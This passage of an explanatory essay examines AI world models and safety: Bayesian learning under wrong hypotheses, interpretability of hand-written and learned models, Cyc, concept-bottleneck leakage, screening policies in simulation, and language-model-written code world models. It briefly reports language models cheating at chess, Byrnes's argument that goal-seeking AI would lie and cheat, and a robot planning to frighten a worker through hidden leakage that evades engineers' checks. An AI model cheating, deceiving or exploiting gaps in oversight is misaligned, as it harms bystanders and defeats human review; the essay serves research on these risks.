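People had a minute per level and the machines had a limited number of steps, so small differences mean little. The language models also learned to win about as quickly as people. But EMPA was more efficient than the language models once it had solved a level. To win the level again, people needed a median of 32 steps and EMPA needed 34, while the language models needed between 45 and 88. Some of the language models tended to repeat their first winning route, including its detours, even when they had already described a shorter one.

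Language models get their head start from training on vast amounts of text, and nobody can list the concepts this has given them. EMPA's concepts can be listed on one page, but they have proved too limited for many purposes. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) notes that VGDL can express only rules about two objects colliding, which makes it hard to go beyond simple arcade games, and that EMPA's inference was slow. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) introduced EMPA's successor, TheoryCoder, in which a language model writes the world model in Python, a general-purpose language. This widens the hypothesis space enormously, and so gives up most of the limits that VGDL placed on what the agent could represent.

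### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayesian agents can go badly wrong when their hypothesis space doesn't include the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 40% and 80%, and starts by giving each a probability of one half.

Each head is half as likely under the 40% hypothesis as under the 80% one, so it halves the odds in favour of 40%. Each tail is three times as likely, so it triples them. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are 3⁴⁰/2⁶⁰, or about 10.5 to 1 in favour of 40%. After 600 heads and 400 tails, they are about 17 billion to 1.

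The agent's two hypotheses are equally far from the truth in percentage points, but Bayes' rule measures distance differently. It favours the hypothesis with the smaller *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth would. For a coin with true probability p and hypothesis q, it is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

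This comes to 0.081 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% one.

The hypothesis that fits the data best doesn't always lead to the best actions. Suppose the agent bets on each toss, winning one point when it is right and losing one when it is wrong. Before it has seen any tosses, its two hypotheses average 60%, so it bets on heads and gains 0.2 points per toss on average. Once it concludes from the data that heads come up only 40% of the time, it switches to tails and loses an average of 0.2 points per toss, while expecting to gain 0.2. It would have done better to learn nothing, or to settle on 80%.

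*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually narrows to a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the model, the prior and the true source of the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that, for a much broader class of models and again under certain conditions, the posterior gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

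Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle down within this set. For example, an agent might watch tosses of a fair coin while considering only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 60%. Both fit equally well, so the odds between them depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. After 10,000 tosses, one side will typically lead by around 100, which makes the agent almost certain of one hypothesis. If the other side later leads by as much, the agent becomes just as certain of the other hypothesis.

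Giving the agent more hypotheses can make matters worse, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In one experiment, a Bayesian learner had to fit a curve to points scattered around a flat line, using anything from a flat line to a polynomial of degree 50. The flat line, the right answer, was available, but all the models wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. In fact, about half the points lay exactly on the line, at the same spot.

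The learner gave most of its probability to complicated curves and made terrible predictions, even though these perfectly accurate points should have helped. In related experiments it eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with up to 100 input variables than with up to 50. The additional variables did no harm when the assumption about noise was correct.

This happens because a blend of wrong hypotheses can predict the data better than any one of them, just as an even mix of 40% and 80% gives the right odds for the coin. Bayes' rule therefore favors the blend, even if its curve is further from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen found this effect in experiments but did not prove it for this kind of model. They admit choosing an especially nasty example and leave open how often real data behave this way. But their result shows that one false assumption in hand-written structure can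 corrupt what an agent learns about everything else.

### When the agent's choices supply its evidence

An agent's beliefs don't affect how a coin lands, but a planning agent uses its beliefs to choose what it will observe. If one of those beliefs is false, the agent may never make the observations that would correct it.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take either of two routes to a customer and considers two hypotheses about how often it will arrive on time.

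| | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 40% | A |
| Hypothesis 2 | 30% | 90% | B |
| Truth | 60% | 80% | B |

If the robot leans towards hypothesis 1, it mostly uses route A and arrives on time on 60% of trips. This is much closer to 70% than to 30%, so its confidence in hypothesis 1 grows and it uses route B even less. If it has good luck on route B early on, the same process convinces it of hypothesis 2. Early chance therefore determines whether it ends up permanently on the worse route.

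Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analysed posterior sampling with two actions and two wrong models. They call the case in the table *self-confirming*. In a *self-defeating* case, taking the action that is best under either model produces evidence against that model. Suppose both routes get the robot there on time about 60% of the time, but one model predicts 90% for the first route and 50% for the second, and the other model predicts the reverse. Whichever route the robot takes, the results fit the other model better, so it switches back and forth forever. In the third case, one model fits better whichever action the agent takes, and the agent settles on that model.

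Regret keeps growing in proportion to time in the self-defeating case, and in the self-confirming case when the agent settles on the wrong action. For the agents with correct structure that Osband and Van Roy studied, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) had already described in general which strategies agents with incorrect structure can settle on. Such a strategy is best given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are the best fit to the data that the strategy produces. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends this to agents that plan over many steps.

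### Can a Bayesian agent allow for its own mistakes?

One remedy is to learn more slowly. In *tempered* updating, the agent raises the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model)^η × P(model)

With η = 1 this is ordinary learning, and with η = 0 the agent ignores the data. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well the agent would have predicted each data point from the ones before it. In the polynomial example it chose an η of about 0.4, and the predictions became very good. When the models were correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary learning.

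But tempering can only help an agent find a good hypothesis among those it already has. With η fixed at 0.1, the agent with the coin would need 1,000 tosses instead of 100 to reach the same confidence in the 40% hypothesis, and it would still end up betting on tails.

Another remedy is a *catch-all hypothesis*, meaning "none of the above". It must assign some probability to the data so that the agent can compare it with the other hypotheses. For the coin, it might treat heads and tails as equally likely. Suppose the agent gives the catch-all a prior of only 1% and divides the rest equally between the hypotheses that the chance of heads is 40% and that it is 80%. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the catch-all has a probability of 89%, and the agent has good reason to stop betting and ask for help.

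This works only if the catch-all predicts better than the wrong models. The warehouse robot's figure of 90% for door D2 is wrong all day, but it predicts far better than a catch-all that expects failure half the time, so the robot would never flag the error. To catch it, the engineers would need an alternative that lets success rates vary over time, which means guessing roughly what they have left out. Even when the catch-all predicts better, the agent can't plan with it, because it doesn't predict what any action will do.

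A third approach is for the agent to replace exact probabilities with a set of them, called a *credal set*, and choose the action whose worst case is best. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) sets out this rule. If the agent believes only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 80%, a bet on heads could lose 0.2 points on average and a bet on tails could lose 0.6, so it doesn't bet. It misses the chance to win but avoids the Bayesian agent's steady losses.

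*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor began to publish in 2020, builds a complete account of learning on this idea. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The warehouse robot could hypothesize that a push through D2 succeeds at least 80% of the time, for whatever reason. That is true all day, although the robot has no variable for the time of day and no concept of a packer. It could then conclude that the three-step plan has a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 of working at the first attempt.

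Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working learning agent of this type in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records the value it had expected in them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. In a test where some uncertainty had no meaningful probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than conventional agents. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the agent chooses its actions by their worst case. It can't yet plan a delivery, because it handles only problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next.

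People still have to make the set wide enough. If the engineers told the agent that the chance of heads was between 20% and 45%, it would bet on tails, expecting to gain at least 0.1 points per toss, but lose 0.2. If they included every disaster they could imagine, the robot might never move, like the one that froze in a crowd. The agent might also be able to learn the right set from data, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies for simple repeated choices. Proposals to calculate an AI's risk of causing harm from its posterior, such as Yoshua Bengio's, have a similar problem, because the calculation can't include a harm that none of the hypotheses describes.

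### Did anyone measure dangerous plans?

All of this research is about how well agents learn, predict or earn rewards. The theorems on factored models and on wrong models in decision problems concern lost reward, Grünwald and van Ommen measured prediction error, and the video game studies counted levels and steps. None of this work tested whether hand-coded structure keeps an agent from harming anyone.

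Tsividis and colleagues counted how often players touched deadly objects. People and EMPA touched them only a handful of times in total, while DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times before learning to stop. An agent that needs fewer accidents to learn what is dangerous would be an improvement in a warehouse. But these objects were dangerous only to the player. EMPA avoids them because touching them loses the game, and it would have no reason to avoid something that hurt only a bystander.

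Some of the games reward manipulation. In one version of Relational, a gnome carrying a potion chases the player, who has to lure it into a fire. In a version of Antagonist, the player can put frosting on burgers so that hungry opponents no longer recognise them as food. VGDL has no concept of belief, but to use this trick EMPA only has to learn that a frosted burger is a different type of object, which opponents don't chase. The designers included chasing and avoiding because people understand games in those terms, but these concepts also let the planner exploit its opponents' goals.

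The games also can't show whether EMPA's narrow model makes it safer than a language model, because both could only move, press an action key or wait. Some language models cheated at chess when they had access to a whole computer, but they would have had no way to cheat in these games.

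## Can people read a world model large enough to be useful?

EMPA's concepts fit on one page, and the warehouse robot's would fit on a postcard. Models this small are easy to read, but they describe only small worlds. An AI that ran a laboratory or a company would need a far larger model, and safety researchers disagree about whether people could read it, even if it consisted of named variables and explicit rules.

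### The sprinkler diagram without its labels

Causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular, have a reputation for being easy to read. In a standard example, the season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram for this example appears twice below, with each line running down from a cause to its effect.

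```
        Season                      x7Q
        /    \                     /   \
  Sprinkler   Rain               k2M   p9R
        \    /                     \   /
         Wet                        t4B
          |                          |
       Slippery                     w8F
```

A computer can reason with the diagram on the left. Suppose on a spring day there is a 50% chance of rain and, independently, a 50% chance that the sprinkler runs. Either one always wets the pavement. The pavement is then wet 75% of the time, and someone who finds it wet should put the chance of rain at 0.50/0.75, or about 67%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was on, they no longer need rain to explain the water, and the chance of rain falls back to 50%.

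The diagram on the right gives the same numbers. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses this to argue that causal models only look readable. The calculations don't use the labels, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects the next day's work.

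Wentworth accepts that causal models were never meant to connect labels to real things, but he thinks interpretability consists of making that connection. If researchers find a neuron in a neural network that responds reliably to trees, they know what it stands for. To do the equivalent for a causal model, they would have to erase the labels and work out from the model's behaviour which node stands for trees. He sees no reason to expect this to be easier. He suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled node.

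The warehouse robot's facts have the same weakness. Suppose a radio tag on the box tells the robot which room it is in. If the tag falls off in the Store and somebody drags the box back to the Hall, the model will still contain In(Box, Store). A checker meant to keep boxes out of the fire exit will find nothing wrong. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth extended his argument to ordinary software. He pointed out that variables in large programs often stop matching their names, and that many common bugs are of this kind.

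### What the format does contribute

Several readers replied that a model's format still matters when its labels are removed. One gave the example of arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A programmer can write this in one short line that adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 12. A neural network may instead learn to turn each number into an angle, combine the angles using sines and cosines, and pick the answer that fits best. Both give the right answer, but the short program is much easier to understand, even if its variable names are meaningless.

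Another reader argued that structure limits what a system can compute. A large causal model combines its local probabilities by a fixed, well-understood procedure, as in the pavement example, whereas a neural network can mix any kind of computation into its numbers. If researchers discovered that a network was just doing probabilistic inference on a huge causal diagram, they would consider this a major advance, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Someone who builds the causal model directly already knows that it works this way.

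Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it. He added that the diagram without the inference procedure is a circuit much like a neural network, and that both restrict which parts can affect which others.

This benefit is real but limited. People who know the inference procedure know that no second planner is hidden inside it, but they can't learn from the procedure what the diagram describes. If the diagram had an unlabelled node for the packer's fear, a planner could frighten her using only ordinary, well-understood inference.

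Other readers objected that the labels in a hand-written model aren't arbitrary, because engineers decide how each variable gets its value. "Season" can come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. One reader described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a bad detector, but anyone who reads the code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. With a neural network, they might discover such failures only after they happen.

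Wentworth replied that he wouldn't call the green-pixel detector interpretable, because it doesn't reliably track trees and anyone who treats it as a tree detector will make mistakes. The two disagree largely about what "interpretable" means. Wentworth is asking whether a variable matches the thing it is named after, while his critic is asking whether people can tell how the variable gets its value and when it will go wrong. Engineers need to know what the critic is asking about to discover that a variable doesn't match its name, and hand-written code usually lets them find out. In the warehouse, they can see that the box's location comes from a tag, so they can ask what happens if the tag falls off.

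### Five parts or a trillion

Steven Byrnes agreed with the point of Wentworth's post but thought its title overstated it. Suppose a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled numbers to solve with a neural network and five with a probabilistic model. The probabilistic model is easier to read. But if the network needs a quadrillion numbers and the probabilistic model needs a trillion, people can read neither, although the ratio is the same. Byrnes expects general intelligence to require models of the larger size, with most of their parts inferred from data.

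A probabilistic programming researcher who posts under the name xuan was more optimistic. Learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but people can usually still follow their structure, because researchers build the hypothesis space from meaningful pieces. For example, one well-known system learns to draw handwritten characters by combining pen strokes, and a person reading one of its programs can see which stroke comes next even if the strokes have no names.

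Byrnes has no objection to the handwriting example, but he doubts that the method would scale. He imagines a model containing everything from the usual colour of tyres to which theorem might help with a given kind of mathematical problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the program that draws characters. He also sees no obvious way to attach English names to the half-formed ideas that a great physicist uses.

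In answer to the claim that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful, xuan gave three examples of large models that people wrote and can use: the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world; RenderMan, which Pixar uses to work out how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of diseases across the world. Perhaps no one person understands the whole of any of these programs, but people designed them and can improve them. Byrnes agreed that readable models can be useful, and claimed only that they are too simple for general intelligence.

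The three programs show that a readable model can be much larger than one person could hold in mind, as long as it divides into parts that different people understand. This is possible because each program covers a subject for which scientists already had a theory, such as mechanics, optics or the spread of infection. The theory keeps the rules short, and the user supplies the details of a particular scene or outbreak. For example, a game engine can simulate a falling cup without containing any facts specific to cups.

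Nobody has a comparable theory of how an office works or why a customer complains. Size isn't the only obstacle. TCAS II, the aircraft warning system, is far smaller than a model of everyday life, yet engineers lost track of the reasons for some of its rules. Some researchers still think a large model can be readable. Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* aims at a powerful, well-structured and easily interpretable world model that isn't part of an agent.

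### Forty years of writing down common sense

Cyc is the longest-running attempt to write such a model by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in July 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, and his company, Cycorp, later took it over. He was still working on it nearly 40 years later, when he discussed it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in the episode *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*.

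With Cyc, Lenat wanted to give a computer the knowledge that writers leave out because every reader has it, such as the fact that water falls out of an overturned cup. His staff wrote this knowledge in a formal language, and a separate program drew conclusions from it. The staff split ambiguous words into separate terms, so a friend in the ordinary sense and a Friend in the Quaker sense would have different entries. By the time Byrnes wrote about Cyc, the work had taken over 1,000 person-years and produced millions of facts.

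People can read each of these facts, but foreseeing what follows from them together is harder. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) retells how Cyc processed a story about a man called Fred shaving. Cyc had a rule that people contain no electrical parts. Because Fred was holding an electric razor, Cyc treated "Fred while shaving" as a thing with electrical parts, and it asked whether he was still a person.

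A reviewer would have approved the rule about electrical parts. The mistake came from combining it with the way Cyc described a man and his razor. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. The facts in most pairs are unrelated, but nobody can find the pairs that matter just by reading the list of facts.

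The question about Fred also shows an advantage of explicit rules. Cyc detected the contradiction, and its programmers could trace it to particular statements and correct them. A neural network might misinterpret the same story without any sign of where the error came from.

Cyc hasn't led to general intelligence, and Byrnes, who admired its readability, didn't think it was on track to. He found a figure of about $5 million for Cycorp's annual revenue but hadn't checked it. One reader guessed from this figure that the whole company might cost $25 million. If so, the market valued each person-year spent writing down common sense at $25,000 or less, which is below the salary for that year.

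Cyc is discouraging evidence about hand-written models of everyday life, but it doesn't prove that people can't write one. It was a single project, and most of the work took place before language models could help draft or check the facts. More than 1,000 person-years were not enough, which gives a rough lower limit on the effort needed.

### Cyc as a dictionary for neural networks

Byrnes saw another use for Cyc. He expects powerful AI systems to learn their own world models, which will be enormous and unlabelled. To find out what is in one, people will need an interface that links readable concepts to pieces of the learned model. He proposed paying Cycorp to release Cyc publicly so that it could supply those concepts.

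The facts in Cyc would help to test whether a concept had been matched to the right piece. Suppose researchers think that a pattern in a network represents a screen door. Cyc contains the fact that air can pass through a screen door, among other facts about screen doors. They could check whether the network's predictions agree with these facts when the pattern is active. If the predictions imply that the object is airtight, the pattern probably represents an ordinary door. Researchers could also label the pattern in plain English, but English is more ambiguous, and Byrnes thought that they might want both.

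In *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, Byrnes widened the proposal to any large, public and clearly labelled model of the world. He suggested building a tool to match its entries automatically to variables inside a language model such as GPT-3. He expected the matches to be fuzzy, with one entry corresponding to several variables and one variable to several entries. He warned that he wasn't an expert in interpretability. In January 2026 he added a note to his original post about Cyc, calling the post "terribly outdated" and directing readers to a revised version.

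The test would catch crude mistakes more easily than subtle ones. A pattern that stands for "looks like a person" would agree with nearly everything Cyc contains about people, but it would also respond to a mannequin and might miss a packer bending down behind a box. A dictionary also has no entry for a concept that people have never had. If a network had learned some regularity in human behaviour that psychologists hadn't noticed, researchers could match everything around it and still fail to identify it, even though a planner might use it to manipulate someone.

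### Making a network use named concepts

Researchers can force a network to use concepts that people have named in advance, instead of labelling the network after training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their tasks was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. The first part of the system estimates 112 attributes from the photograph, such as wing colour. The second part predicts the species from these estimates alone.

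The system was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. A person could also correct an attribute, for example by telling the system that the wings were brown, and the system would update its prediction. Such corrections made the final predictions considerably more accurate.

This seems to answer Wentworth only partly. The researchers trained each variable to match its label and could measure how often it did, but a variable can match its label and also carry other information, a problem called *leakage*.

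It could arise in the warehouse as follows. Suppose a camera watches door D2, and a network has to report a single named concept, the probability that the door is open. A second part of the system uses this number to predict whether a push will succeed. The door stands open all day, but the packer is in the way every morning. If the engineers train both parts together to predict pushes accurately, the system might settle on these values:

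| Time | What the camera shows | Reported probability that D2 is open | Predicted success of a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Open door, packer | 0.95 | 80% |
| Afternoon | Open door, no packer | 0.99 | 100% |

Both reports are correct in that the door is open. An engineer will read 0.95 and 0.99 as two confident statements about the door, but the second part of the system uses the small difference between them to detect the packer.

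Leakage undermines the safety argument for leaving people out of a model, because it can let a robot plan to move a person even when the engineers' list of concepts contains no person. If the robot learns how its actions affect the number reported for how open a door is, it may discover that sounding a siren raises that number from 0.95 to 0.99. It can then plan to sound the siren before each push, which the model represents as making an open door slightly more open.

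If the engineers rounded the report to "open" or "closed", the robot would lose its information about the packer and go back to predicting 90% all day. Rounding also works less well when there are many concepts. With 112 yes-or-no attributes, a network can encode extra information in the pattern of its errors on the less important ones. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tried several natural remedies for leakage and found that none fully worked.

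Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) argue in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage occurs partly because the list of concepts is too short for the task. A network that can't predict well using only the named concepts gains accuracy by encoding other information in them. Their remedy includes adding unnamed variables, which can carry whatever the list lacks. The named concepts become much more accurate, and corrections to them work better, but people can no longer read everything that a prediction depends on. In a robot that is supposed to know nothing about people, information about the packer would most likely be in the unnamed variables.

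### A Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

Named concepts have helped researchers find at least one mistake they hadn't known about. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing agents that first turn the screen into a list of objects. Each agent then calculates relations that people have defined, such as the distance between two objects, and chooses its action based only on those relations.

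In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball. When the researchers examined what their agent's choices depended on, they found that it used the position of the opponent's paddle, whereas a human player would watch the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle usually indicates the height of the ball. The agent could therefore win by tracking the wrong object, and nobody could tell this from its score. When the researchers removed the opponent from the agent's inputs, it learned to play by following the ball.

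People had been training networks to play Pong for about a decade, so this is a good result for readable models. It also suggests that the problem is common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues made Atari games easier in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. The agents' scores fell sharply because the changes removed shortcuts the agents had relied on.

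Pong is an easy case for an inspector, though. It has three moving objects, and so three pairs to consider, and everyone knows that a player should watch the ball. A warehouse with 1,000 objects would have almost half a million pairs. For many of those pairs, nobody could say in advance whether a sensible robot should take the relation between the two objects into account.

### Screening plans in an unreadable model

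People might not need to read a whole world model if they could use it to test what an agent will do. Byrnes and a reader, Valentin Forch, discussed this idea in 2026 in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*.

In that post, Byrnes argues that an AI able to found companies or invent new sciences must have some way to find actions that work. It could imitate people, but he doesn't think imitation would take it far beyond what people already know. Otherwise it has to search for actions that achieve its goals. Such a search uses any means available, so he expects it to produce lying and cheating whenever they help, unless programmers find a way to prevent this.

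Forch suggested separating the agent's world model from its policy, the part that chooses actions. Once people have worked out what the states of the world model mean, they can run the policy inside it and check the predicted results. If the policy kills 200 million people in the simulation, or does noticeably more harm than people cause in everyday life, they discard the policy and keep the model. They could also plant tempting opportunities to misbehave in the simulation.

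Byrnes asked how anyone would recognise the harm in a plan. He imagined a world model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections, in which a plan would be a list of several thousand nodes. One connection might record that node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209. This might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody would know. The agent would also consult and change the model about five times a second, as he thinks people do.

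The hardest part would be reviewing the changes an agent makes to its model. If a person could label each node in one minute, 10 million nodes would take about 83 years of full-time work, far less than Cyc took. Checking a billion connections at that rate would take about 8,300 years of work, which would be expensive but conceivable for a large industry. But an agent that changed its model five times a second would make 144,000 changes in an eight-hour day, and reviewing them at a minute each would take 300 people the whole day. A node whose meaning nobody knows would probably take much longer than a minute.

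Forch replied that people wouldn't have to understand everything at once. He expects far fewer than 100 high-level states to be active at any moment, which is about as many as a person can imagine together. Researchers could pick these out by checking which states stay the same when the input changes slightly. He thinks this would be easier than the work Anthropic was already doing to interpret language models. People also wouldn't have to review each decision, because a policy that had passed the test could then run at full speed.

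His proposal has another advantage that he doesn't mention. To screen for mass death, people only need to find the few nodes that stand for people being alive or dead, and be sure that they have found them all. This is a much smaller job than reading the whole model, and it doesn't require labels for tyres and hubcaps. But it only covers harms that somebody thought to look for, and because of leakage, a model could contain information about people in nodes that appear to be about something else.

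The test would also need many runs to catch rare behaviour. If a policy does something terrible in one simulated run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. The simulation has to predict the future accurately as well.

Byrnes's point about constant changes is harder to answer, because a policy can stay the same while the model it uses changes. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy is to choose the plan with the highest predicted chance of success. The engineers test it before anyone has tried the fast push, and it behaves well in every simulated run. The next week, the robot adds the results of 1,000 fast pushes to its model. Its policy has not changed since the test, but it now chooses the fast push, which frightens the packer every morning.

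## Can machines write the model while people check it?

Cyc's staff spent over 1,000 person-years writing down common sense by hand. A language model can write a simulator of a small game without that much human effort, which suggests that people and machines could share the work. People choose the language of the world model, such as Python or a list of permitted concepts. A machine writes the model in that language, and people or automatic tests check it for mistakes.

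### Write, test, rewrite, plan

In a *code world model*, a language model writes the transition model as a program. A test runs the program on recorded actions and compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes. Any mismatch goes back to the language model, which rewrites the program. Once the program fits the record, a planner uses it to search for actions that reach the goal.

Suppose the packer now blocks door D2 all morning, but jumps aside when the robot sounds its horn. The engineers' log includes the time of each push and whether the horn sounded, but not the packer. The language model might need three drafts:

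| Logged push through D2 | Box ends up in | Draft 1: always works | Draft 2: works after noon | Draft 3: works after noon or with the horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m., no horn | Store | Right | Right | Right |
| 9 a.m., no horn | Hall | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 9 a.m., horn | Store | Right | Wrong | Right |

The third draft is short:

```python
def push_through_D2(hour, horn):
    if hour >= 12 or horn:
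        return "Store"
    return "Hall"
```

The program passes every test, and a planner that uses it will sound the horn every morning. Anyone who knows Python can read the code in seconds. But it doesn't mention a person, so an engineer might assume that the horn triggers an automatic door. To understand the program, the engineer has to find out why the horn works, which nobody can learn from the code.

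A narrower language would have kept the horn out. But a program that could refer only to rooms, doors and boxes would have to make the same prediction for 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., so it could never pass all the tests. The engineers would have to either accept a model with known errors or let the machine use more concepts.

### From grid worlds to Atari

Much of the recent work builds on *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024). WorldCoder writes a program that must explain what the agent has observed and must also let a planner find a reward. The second condition makes the agent optimistic. If it has seen a locked door but no reward, it can write a program in which opening the door earns one, then test that by trying to open the door. In a warehouse, the same optimism could lead the agent to suppose that it can clear a blocked doorway by driving at the obstacle.

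Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on grid worlds and task planning. It needed less experience than neural networks that learn by trial and error, and less computation than agents that consult a language model as they act. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that WorldCoder saves computation because, once the program exists, the agent can plan by running Python without calling the language model again.

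WorldCoder doesn't scale well. Its agent has to search the program for a plan, so a correct program isn't enough if the search fails. *OPINE-World* reports a rerun of WorldCoder on six small grid puzzles with a newer language model. WorldCoder mastered four, but on the fifth its planner found no way to a reward in 24 hours of computing time, so it never reached the sixth.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, concluded that a single program for a complicated game was too hard to find. They had a language model write hundreds of small ones, each covering one aspect of the game, and combined their predictions:

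P(next | history) ∝ p₁(next | history)^θ₁ × p₂(next | history)^θ₂ × …

Each weight θ reflects how well a program helps explain the data, and the system deletes programs with very low weights. In the warehouse, one program might give every push a 90% chance of success, with a weight of 1. A second might give a push on a silent morning a 10% chance, with a weight of 2. For a push on a silent morning, the product is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for success and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for failure. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a 10% chance of success.

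The researchers tested this on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb ladders and avoid skulls to fetch a key. An object detector, which they had to adjust by hand for each game, identified the objects on the screen for the system. The system started from a recording of under 1,000 frames, followed by at most 3,000 steps of practice.

| Agent | Pong (−21 to 21) | Montezuma's Revenge |
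|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| Neural network, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| Neural network, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost badly at Pong, but it was the only system that fetched the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Its model of that game predicted the whole next observation correctly for only 31% of random test frames. Extra rules that excluded physically impossible scenes barely changed this accuracy but raised the planner's successes from two to five out of nine tries. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with it.

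### Checking against a rulebook

Board games are a favourable case because their rules are already written down. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a system by Lehrach and colleagues (2025) that turns a game's written rules into a Python simulator. The system then chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations and explores the promising ones most. Snorkel AI's *Code world models and autoharness for LLM agents*, a talk about this kind of system, adds that the language model receives recordings of random play as well as the rules. People define the program's interface in advance, and the language model writes the code that implements it.

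Random play is a weak test of a world model. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested their Pong models on frames from random play, all the methods did about equally well, because a random player rarely hits the ball. A model with the wrong rule for hitting the ball could pass nearly all such tests. A person can also check a board game program against the rulebook, but nobody has a rulebook for the packer.

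Exact replay also fails when the same action can have different results. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) describes a system that instead compares a program's probabilities with observed frequencies. The experiments include two search tasks for real mobile robots. This kind of test can also miss errors. The original warehouse model would pass it perfectly, even though its 90% success rate for door D2 was wrong all day.

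### Near-perfect scores, with or without a program

The strongest results of 2026 come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. Its main score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1%.

OPINE-World raised the score of GPT-5.5 from 0.5% to 84.3% on the 25 public games. Its designers compared it with four other systems using the same language model, and the best of those scored 63.7%. OPINE-World keeps notes in English about ideas that are still too vague to program and a record of which effects are uncertain, so that it can test them.

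Removing this record lowered the score with another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 78.4% to 58.2%. The drop came from missed effects rather than inaccurate programs. In nine games where the two versions reached different levels, the reduced version correctly modelled 96% of the effects it saw, but it saw only 449 different effects, compared with 920 for the full version. A program can therefore pass nearly every test and still leave out about half of the effects that more exploration would have revealed.

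*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) examined whether the program was necessary at all. It compared four versions of an agent, all of which could write and run code. The simplest version only had to keep a written description of the game. The other three also had to maintain a simulator, under increasingly strict requirements.

| What the agent had to maintain | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort |
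|---|---|---|
| A description in English | 72.5% | 96.0% |
| A description and a program | 69.7% | Not tested |
| The same, with regular simplification | 73.1% | Not tested |
| The same, with exact replay tests | 74.8% | 98.8% |

Both tested versions completed all 183 levels with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the one with replay tests used over three times as much computation. The games were public before that model's release, so some may have been in its training data. Even so, a developer who cares only about performance has less and less reason to require a program that people can read.

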